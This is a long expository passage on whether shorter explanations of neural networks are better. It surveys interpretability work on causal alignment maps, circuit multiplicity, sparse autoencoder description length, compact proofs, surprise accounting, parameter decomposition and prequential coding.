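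The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. For example, suppose a network outputs whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, and someone claims that it first computes "at least one is yes" and "both are yes". Each of the four possible inputs produces a different pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input from its pattern, write the value of "at least one is yes" into one coordinate and record the input in the others.

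If that value is swapped to "no" when the input is (yes, no), the algorithm says the answer should change from "different" to "same". No real input produces a "no" in that coordinate together with a record of (yes, no), so the map can translate this combination back into any unused activations that make the network output "same". The network passes the test only because the map was built from the answers.

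Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One set of experiments used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the researchers aligned this algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes the network performs the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, which can do the task.

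If a method finds an algorithm in a random network, we learn almost nothing from finding the same algorithm in a trained one. The map between the algorithm and the network needs some limit, and limiting its complexity is the obvious choice. The algorithm in these experiments was very simple, with only one intermediate variable. All the complexity was in the map, so anyone who judges an explanation by its length has to count the map as well as the algorithm.

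### How simple the map has to be

Most researchers allow only linear maps, but these can still be long. A rotation of 1,000 activations has 499,500 adjustable numbers. Linear maps can also lead to false discoveries. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

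Allowing only linear maps can also be too strict. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate, although they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same difficulty arose earlier with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Researchers proposed several solutions, including choosing probes by description length, but none resolved it.

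One could try to judge explanations by a test on new data instead of by simplicity. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. Requiring maps to work for new names would therefore have ruled this one out without any measure of complexity. But the maps did work on ordinary held-out sentences, even for random networks, so the new data have to differ from the training data in the right way, and deciding which differences matter also requires judgement.

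Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow. They see this as a new form of a problem raised by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that claims about which computation a physical system performs become trivial under a loose enough definition. They think the choice of maps should depend on what we want from explanations, above all prediction and generalisation.

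They also give a reason to prefer a simpler algorithm even if it describes the network less accurately. Suppose a network follows the pair-matching algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception describes the network perfectly, but we can call the exception a mistake only if we take the network to be carrying out the simpler algorithm. They also raise the possibility that attributing simpler algorithms to networks leads to better predictions in general.

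### Many explanations for one network

Even a strict preference for short explanations may leave many candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which tests whether two yes-or-no inputs differ.

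They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers when everything else is removed. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where swaps had the predicted effects. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

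Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network in this comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four functions.

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singles out one explanation, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Two ways of computing XOR illustrate the difficulty:

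- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both circuits have three two-input gates, so they are equally simple if negations aren't counted. If every "not" counts as a gate, the first has four gates and the second has five. It would be strange if a fact about what happens inside the network depended on how we count gates.

Defenders of simplicity can reply that a standard can be useful without selecting a single explanation. Requiring short explanations would still exclude the list of weights and most lookup tables. Méloux and colleagues themselves doubt that a unique explanation is always necessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Méloux and colleagues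 report that defenders of one search method for alignments gave this kind of answer when critics argued that the method can work through normally dormant pathways. In the same exchange, Wu, Geiger and colleagues add in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the critics' definition of an illusion also applies to explanations that seem intuitive and desirable.

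This reply is weaker when someone wants to change a particular part of a network, because two explanations that place the same variable in different units imply different changes. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not show where each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network and algorithm. More experiments on the network might show which location is right, but comparing the explanations' lengths won't.

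Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every part an explanation leaves out. Their networks were tiny, and the problem may be less severe in large ones, but the researchers argue that anyone who expects this has to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

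### Simplified versions that fail on new data

Researchers often explain a network by studying a simplified version of it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such versions still behave like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right type, a transformer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does by comparing vectors (lists of numbers) that it computes for each position.

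Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified version did poorly on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The directions they kept seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to miss finer details that matter for unfamiliar strings.

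Another simplified version, in which each position attended only to the bracket with the highest score, erred in the other direction. It matched the original network on new patterns but did slightly better on deeply nested strings, so anyone relying on it would have expected the network to succeed in some cases where it fails.

The researchers found similar gaps in transformers trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. When the researchers simplified one component that helps copy earlier words, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because programmers' code contains other clues to the right bracket.

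One reply is that the testing was at fault, since nobody should trust a simplified version checked only on familiar data. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the simplified version was accurate but not fruitful. Friedman and colleagues agree that building it from more varied data might help in some cases. But they point out that this kind of simplification tends to remove features that account for little of the variation in the data, even if those features matter for new inputs. They studied small models and simplified one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit might make the gaps larger. Researchers want explanations largely to predict what a network will do in situations they haven't tested, where a simplified version is least reliable.

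### Networks without a short explanation

A short and accurate explanation may not exist. Like a random string, a function chosen at random almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full list of its outputs. For such a function, preferring short explanations can only lead to inaccurate ones.

But trained networks are not random functions. Méloux and colleagues note that mechanistic interpretability assumes a network's behaviour has a simpler explanation than the network itself, and they cite some evidence for this, including pruning studies in which researchers remove many of a network's connections with little loss of performance. This evidence is limited, because a network with 410 million weights would still have 41 million after being pruned to a tenth of its size. And if a network has memorised thousands of unrelated facts, a complete explanation of its answers would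 have to include them.

Researchers can respond by explaining only part of a model's behavior. An account of how a model chooses between two names can be short even if no account of the whole model is. They can also accept some errors, as in the rule with 20 exceptions, as long as they report how many. A network with no short explanation may still have come from a training process that is easy to describe.

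Failing to find a short explanation does not prove that none exists, because the search may be too difficult. Méloux and colleagues cite results showing that many questions about a network's internal workings are computationally hard.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

People may like simple explanations because of their own limits. Dubova and colleagues distinguish understanding how a model works from using the model to understand the world, and argue that having few components can help people understand how a model works because they can keep track of them. Doctors, for example, have used small decision trees to decide which accident victims to treat first. But people can feel they understand a simple model when they don't. In a 2012 study, academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a linear regression with a single variable and did not notice.

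A model with few components can still be hard to understand. A single parameter that makes a model as flexible as the sine class is very hard to interpret. But one model of working memory contains thousands of simulated neurons and still makes sense to researchers who think in terms of brain areas. Grouping the parts well can help more than reducing their number, and the right grouping depends on what the reader already knows.

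When an explanation is meant for people, the limits of human memory and attention are still a good reason to keep it short, though they don't make it more likely to be true. The best length depends on the audience. Dubova and colleagues note that science done with the help of AI may escape some of these human limits. For example, a program that checks explanations could use one too long for a person to read.

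### Sign of truth, aid to understanding or tie-breaker

People who recommend simple explanations may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different support.

If simplicity is a sign of truth, the shorter of two equally accurate explanations is more likely to describe what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this view, citing the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argued that simplicity is evidence of truth. Researchers could test this view on networks whose mechanisms are already known by checking whether shorter explanations are correct more often. It would probably hold if training tends to produce simple mechanisms.

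The triviality result supports the weaker claim that researchers must allow only a narrow range of maps, because an alignment is good evidence when it would have been hard to find in a network that doesn't use the algorithm. As with model classes, the range can be narrow without being simple. A short list of complicated maps could work just as well if it were fixed before anyone looked at the network.

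Simplicity is valuable as an aid to understanding if it helps people with tasks such as predicting a network's behaviour or repairing a fault. Researchers can test this by giving people different explanations of the same network and comparing how well they perform these tasks. A list of the network's weights would fail this test, even though it is accurate. A misleading summary could pass if the test included only familiar cases.

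Simplicity can also be used only to break ties between equally good explanations. Dubova and colleagues contrast this with methods that trade simplicity against fit, as hard-to-varyness does. A tie-breaker seems safer because it never sacrifices accuracy, but whether two explanations tie depends on which tests researchers have run. The four-direction version of the bracket network nearly tied with the original until Friedman and colleagues tried new patterns. A strict tie-breaker also cannot reject the list of weights in favour of a one-page summary that is right 99% of the time, because the list is more accurate. Anyone who prefers the summary has to say how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter explanation.

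## Methods that measure the length of an explanation

Several research teams have tried to measure the trade-off between an explanation's accuracy and its length, often in bits. A small arithmetic task shows what such a measurement has to include.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers between 0 and 112, then subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. A table of all the answers has 113² = 12,769 entries. Each entry takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. Since a + b equals b + a, leaving out the repeats reduces this to about 44,000 bits.

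Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out the algorithm they had learned, which turns addition into rotation about a circle. For a frequency k, the network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same for b. Trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle, without any step that adds a and b directly. Finally, each possible answer c gets the score

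score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with one term for each frequency, and the network outputs the c with the highest score. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. Several frequencies help because a wrong answer that comes close on one usually does badly on another. The transformers used between three and eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

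A Python program for these steps, with five frequencies, takes about 150 characters. At 8 bits per character, that is 1,200 bits, about a seventieth of the full table. But the expression (a+b)%113 gives the same answers in 9 characters, or 72 bits. If we wanted only the shortest account of the outputs, we would say that the network adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113. That description gives the correct answer for every input but misdescribes how the network computes it.

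The 1,200 bits also leave out the description of how the program corresponds to the network, including where the network represents each cosine and sine. If the network represents each number with 128 activations, reading off one cosine or sine takes a weighted sum of 128 terms. Ten such sums at 8 bits per weight take 10,240 bits, over eight times the length of the program. The later steps need locations too, and any differences between the network's scores and the program's require a list of corrections. The count also omits the code for computing cosines because Python has a built-in function for this, which another language might not.

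Even the number of frequencies a network uses is a poor guide to the length of its explanation. Networks with one hidden layer and no attention used all 56 available frequencies, but stating "all of them" takes fewer bits than listing five particular frequencies.

### Counting features or counting bits

Nobody has a formula like this for most of what a language model does, so researchers often start by looking for recognisable parts in its activations. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, whose encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed vector for each active feature, scaled by the feature's strength. Researchers usually judge simplicity by L₀, the average number of active features per input.

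L₀ takes no account of how many features there are to choose from. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, instead ask how many bits it would take to send the activations to someone who already has the decoder. They use a two-part code, with the feature strengths as one part and the decoder as the other, and give an approximate upper limit for the first part:

description length ≲ L₀(B + log₂ D).

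Here D is the number of features in the dictionary, the list of all available features, and B is the number of bits for each strength. Identifying an active feature takes log₂ D bits, so each one requires more bits when the dictionary is larger.

The table applies the formula to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with B = 7. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Description of the activations at one token | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits |
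|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, whereas their formula adds them. When the two are added, the sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. The last row would score best on L₀ alone, even though every text in it has its own feature and nobody learns what texts have in common.

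The comparison is also a little unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact. The bit counts leave out the dictionaries. At 7 bits per number, the autoencoder's 25,000 feature vectors take about 134 million bits, so it takes about 34,000 tokens for the savings over raw activations to match the size of the dictionary. The dictionary in the last row could never save as many bits as it takes to store.

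Counting bits matters for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several specialised ones. For example, researchers have found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can keep these two, or it can learn three that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The last column gives the bits needed to specify which features are active, coding each feature separately.

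| Inputs with both A and B | Features learned | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | Three | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | Three | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Splitting lowers the number of active features in both cases, but it saves bits only if A and B often occur together. Sometimes the shorter description has more active features. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.94 bits per input. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only if there is an animal, takes 0.92 bits but raises the average number of active features from 0.2 to 0.3.

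Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders of different widths with the same reconstruction error. The features in narrow dictionaries were small fragments of digits. Those in the widest dictionaries were close to whole digits, as if the autoencoder had memorised examples. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that many digits share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset, and the researchers judged by eye that strokes are the meaningful parts.

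The goal is the shortest description that lets people understand each feature separately, because 25,000 features form over 312 million pairs, too many to examine. A general-purpose compressor might save more bits by coding features jointly, but people couldn't read the result. The description language therefore has a fixed dictionary, a separate code for each feature and a chosen numerical precision. It describes only the activations, not how the network computes them.

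### Turning an explanation into a proof

Another way to measure an explanation is by what it helps someone prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Each transformer gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, and copies the number that gets the most attention.

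A proof in this method combines an argument that holds for any network of the same form with a computation that takes one network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The computation uses the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open, so a mistaken explanation can make the guarantee useless but not false. The best proofs have a short computation and a bound close to the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that the method therefore tests accuracy and simplicity together.

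The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and needs no explanation of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the fact that if one of these one-layer transformers is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is right on any sequence that mixes them. Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, because they get little attention. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

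| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Small numbers treated alike, attention simplified | 2 million | 31.6% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length that simplified the attention, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplification more closely. This is some evidence that the bound reflects how faithful the explanation is, but the bound also depends on the proof writer's skill. For example, the proof in the fourth row lacks a better way to bound a sum of two terms when one of them barely changes. Adding it doubles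 the guarantee and keeps the proof about the same length.

Small unexplained errors were the main obstacle. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and that product is very close to a much simpler matrix. But a proof that simplifies the four matrices separately must allow for the worst possible combination of their errors, which makes its guarantee useless. The errors do not combine that way, but Gross and colleagues found no short argument to show it.

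This method measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations, which can differ sharply from the length of a program. "Try every input" is one of the shortest programs for checking a network, but it is the longest proof in the table. The method also doesn't count the work of finding the explanation or the length of the general argument.

### Two rival explanations of group operations

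Compact proofs have been most useful in a dispute about networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to output the result of doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The rotations in the algorithm for addition modulo 113 are a special case. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm, which relies on cosets. One coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to third place. On their account, each hidden unit helps detect whether the answer lies outside one such set and, if it does, shifts the network's confidence towards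 the answers outside it.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn these accounts into proofs. The matrix account leaves out how the hidden units carry out the multiplication, and they could get no useful bound from it. The coset account gave a lower bound of 0% for each of the 100 networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects.

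They then found that both teams had described real properties of the hidden units. In their own explanation, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and the network has at least one hidden unit for each ordered pair of these vectors. Each of these units has both properties that the earlier teams reported. The new explanation also specifies how the units work together, which the earlier ones did not.

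The proof based on Wu and colleagues' explanation took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for about half. In many of the failures, Wu and colleagues could see where the network departed from their explanation. For instance, some networks lacked units for certain pairs of vectors.

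A poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may assume worse cases than necessary. Wu and colleagues admit that this may have happened when they translated the coset account into a proof. A good bound is much stronger evidence in favour of an explanation. Stander and colleagues' causal experiments are weaker evidence for the coset account, because the results pointed in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm.

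Their explanation also accounts for a preference that Chughtai and colleagues had found puzzling. Two of the representations use 4 × 4 matrices, yet networks learn one of them much more often. The matrices in the favoured representation permute a set of 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 hidden units. The other representation needs at least 10 vectors, and therefore at least 100 units. Across the representations of this group, simplicity predicts how often networks learn each one when it is measured by the number of vectors, but not when it is measured by the size of the matrices.

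Wu and colleagues had to write their proof procedure by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could, in principle, construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with a single set of features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories, the method gave informative bounds for individual feedforward layers but not for the whole model. The explanation treats each hidden unit as if only its strongest feature mattered, so the other features add to the error. Keeping only the strongest feature at each unit retained about 60% of a layer's performance with a crosscoder trained to reduce this overlap between features, compared with 10% with an ordinary crosscoder.

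### Adding up surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to bound every interaction between a network's parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. ARC proposes instead to assume that a network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but without any known pattern in the digits, a tenth is the best guess. That estimate can be revised if someone finds a pattern. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but they don't guarantee a level of accuracy as a proof does.

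ARC judges these explanations by

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Its worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The circuit's two halves feed into a final gate, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of explanation, in bits | Remaining surprise, in bits | Total |
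|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE has 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate reduces the surprise of each TRUE to 0.415 bits. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates saves barely more bits than it takes to describe the pattern. But combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. One of the two halves must therefore output TRUE, which reduces the remaining surprise to 0 bits.

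Both terms in surprise accounting are in bits, so they can be added without deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation. That decision is necessary when weighing a proof's length against the tightness of its bound. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if the network has memorised unrelated facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

The length of an explanation depends on the default expectations in this method, as it depends on the choice of language in others. The figure of 23 bits is based on the assumptions that AND and OR are equally likely and that each NOT gate is equally likely to be present or absent. If circuits often contained a negated copy of one of their own halves, finding one would be less surprising and the same explanation would take fewer bits.

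ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The comparison is easy for the circuit, because its designer knows how he built it. For a neural network, ARC expects researchers will have to search for explanations while the network trains. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC's current goal is to make predictions about a network's outputs that are provably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling.

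### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition breaks down a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders break down the activations those weights produce. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write all of a network's weights as a sum of components, which they train to meet three conditions. The components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple.

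Simplicity here means low rank. A matrix of rank one is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one takes 2,000 numbers to write down instead of a million. The length of the explanation for one output is the sum of the ranks of all the matrices in the components that output needs, although the training uses a smoother substitute. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. Apollo Research, where they worked, adds that this took a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed several mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a second version that needed less computation and was less sensitive to its settings.

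In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into rank-one pieces, of which about 10,000 played some part in the model's behaviour. On average, the model needed only 205 of these pieces at each position in a text. When the researchers kept only the pieces their method marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training computation.

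Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately bad decomposition to show that counting active components can mislead. It has a separate component for every training example, chosen to produce the right output for that example alone. Every explanation is then one component long, but the whole collection is a lookup table. To rule this out, they require the output to stay nearly the same when they remove any combination of the supposedly unimportant components, in whole or in part, and they use an optimiser to look for the most damaging combinations.

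The language model met this requirement only in part. The divergence between its original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, so removing "unimportant" pieces had drastically changed the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, but they do not aim for complete robustness because the optimiser can also add up many tiny effects that hardly ever matter.

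Rank has a weakness of its own. If two unrelated mechanisms read from directions v and w and write to the same direction u, their sum is

uvᵀ + uwᵀ = u(v + w)ᵀ,

which still has rank one. The researchers did find pieces that seemed to do two unrelated jobs. They therefore added a penalty that falls more heavily on pieces in frequent use, and justified it in bits. An error in a piece affects every input that needs it, so the more often the model uses a piece, the more precisely one has to specify it.

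They also compared their parameter decomposition method with transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using sparse features. No single count was fair to both methods, so they used three: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed layer, and active parameters. Parameter decomposition gave the better trade-off on all three when each method was trained in its usual way. It no longer had a consistent advantage when both were trained for the same objective.

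*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tests a related decomposition on larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have roughly two and eight billion parameters. On both models, this decomposition's localisation scores are about twice those of Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

There is no settled way to measure the length of an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues minimise the length of a description of the weights that a model uses on each input, but they want a short description of the computation those weights perform. They use rank and frequency of use as stand-ins for the length of that second description, and call a general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity of a piece of the model "an open problem".

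## Judging the training process instead of the trained network

Some researchers propose explaining and judging the program that produced a trained network, along with everything else that goes into training, instead of the network itself.

### A hundred lines of code, millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. They say that students learn to understand the code in an ordinary course. Although researchers can inspect every weight, Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how such a network distinguishes a cat from a dog. They conclude that, at least for now, researchers should try to understand the architecture, the loss and the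 learning rule.

Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on what can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Writers of instruction books have tried to produce one, but any short list leaves out many rules that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is like Go. Adults know that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones, and no general principle implies these facts. Most of the information in a working model therefore comes from the world, which is complicated. When they wrote, attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had stalled at about 100,000 parameters, and people could not interpret the resulting networks.

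The papers on AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, a Go program, state where the data came from and give the architecture, the loss and the learning procedure in a few equations. Someone who knows these details can vary them and build something new.

### What the recipe takes for granted

Kolmogorov complexity makes the argument more precise. Suppose training is deterministic, so that the same code, data and random seed (the number that fixes every random choice) always produce the same weights. A program that contains all three and runs the training will print the weights, so

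K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c,

where the constant c covers the instructions for putting the parts together.

The size of this bound depends on what the reader of the program already has. Suppose a network has 10 million 32-bit weights, which fill 320 million bits. The code has 100 lines of 40 characters, the seed has 64 bits, and the data are a million photographs of 100 kilobytes, each with one of 1,000 labels. The table leaves out c.

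| What the reader already has | What the program must contain | Bound on the weights, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Code, seed, photographs, labels | 800 billion |
| The photographs | Code, seed, labels | 10 million |
| The photographs and labels | Code, seed | 32,000 |

The first bound is useless because it is 2,500 times the size of the weights. The last is about 10,000 times smaller than the weights, but only because it takes the data as given. Lillicrap and Kording's recipe does the same when it points to a dataset instead of including it. The 32,000-bit figure also depends on having a large library of ready-made routines.

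The bound also doesn't distinguish a network that has learned a great deal from one that has learned nothing. If we shuffle all the labels with a second random seed, the program grows by a few hundred bits at most, so the bound on the network's weights hardly changes. But the network can then only memorise, since the labels no longer have anything to do with the photographs.

### Sending labels instead of weights

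Prequential coding, which goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid, separates learning from memorising. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree beforehand on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed.

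Alice sends the first few labels without using a model. She and Bob then train identical networks on those labels and use the networks' predictions to encode the next block. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave it, so the length ranges from almost no bits for a confident correct prediction to many for a confident mistake. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before encoding each new block. Once Bob has all the labels, he can train on them and get exactly Alice's network, even though she never sent any weights.

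Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels and ten classes.

| Labels sent | Labels already used for training | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 0 | 3.32 | 830 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 1.5 | 375 |
| 501–750 | 500 | 0.6 | 150 |
| 751–1,000 | 750 | 0.3 | 75 |

The total is 1,430 bits, compared with 3,322 for sending every label without a model. The calculation does not use the number of weights. A larger network gives a shorter code if it predicts the next block better.

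Blier and Ollivier measured the code's length on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The two rows for weights include only the weights, so a complete code would be even longer.

| Code | MNIST, in kilobits | CIFAR-10, in kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
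| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

With the prequential code, these networks compress the digit labels to about a fiftieth of their original length, although they would appear to compress nothing if judged by the size of their weights. A network can memorise random labels perfectly, but almost no set of random labels can be compressed, for the same reason that most strings have no short program.

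One defect of this code is that large networks often predict badly when they have seen few examples, and these early losses stay in the total. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks beat the model-free code on new CIFAR-10 labels after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 before its running total was lower. Switching between models as examples accumulate reduces this problem. The total must also count the training program that Alice and Bob agree on, because if that program already contained the labels, Alice could convey them without sending any bits. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) therefore adds the complexity of the learning algorithm to the code length and treats the sum as a bound on the complexity of the data.

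### How many of the bits belong to the network?

The 1,430 bits in the example describe the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, Blier and Ollivier subtract the number of bits Alice would need to send the labels if Bob had the final network from the start. If that is 0.1 bits per label, or 100 bits in all, the remainder, which statisticians call the regret, is 1,330 bits. For 1,000 random labels that the network had memorised, the regret would be around 3,300 bits or more, because each label was unpredictable when Alice sent it but would take almost no bits to send if Bob had the final network. So the regret, unlike the bound on Kolmogorov complexity, goes up when we shuffle the labels.

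The subtraction was originally only an informal argument, because all the bits Alice sends encode labels, not weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it. For deterministic training, the expected regret is at least the average length of the trained weights in a particular code. That code gives short descriptions to weights that the same training procedure would often produce from the same inputs, as the labels vary. A network is simple in this sense if it is a typical product of its training process. Nobody can write the code down for a real network, and the theorem does not cover length in an ordinary programming language.

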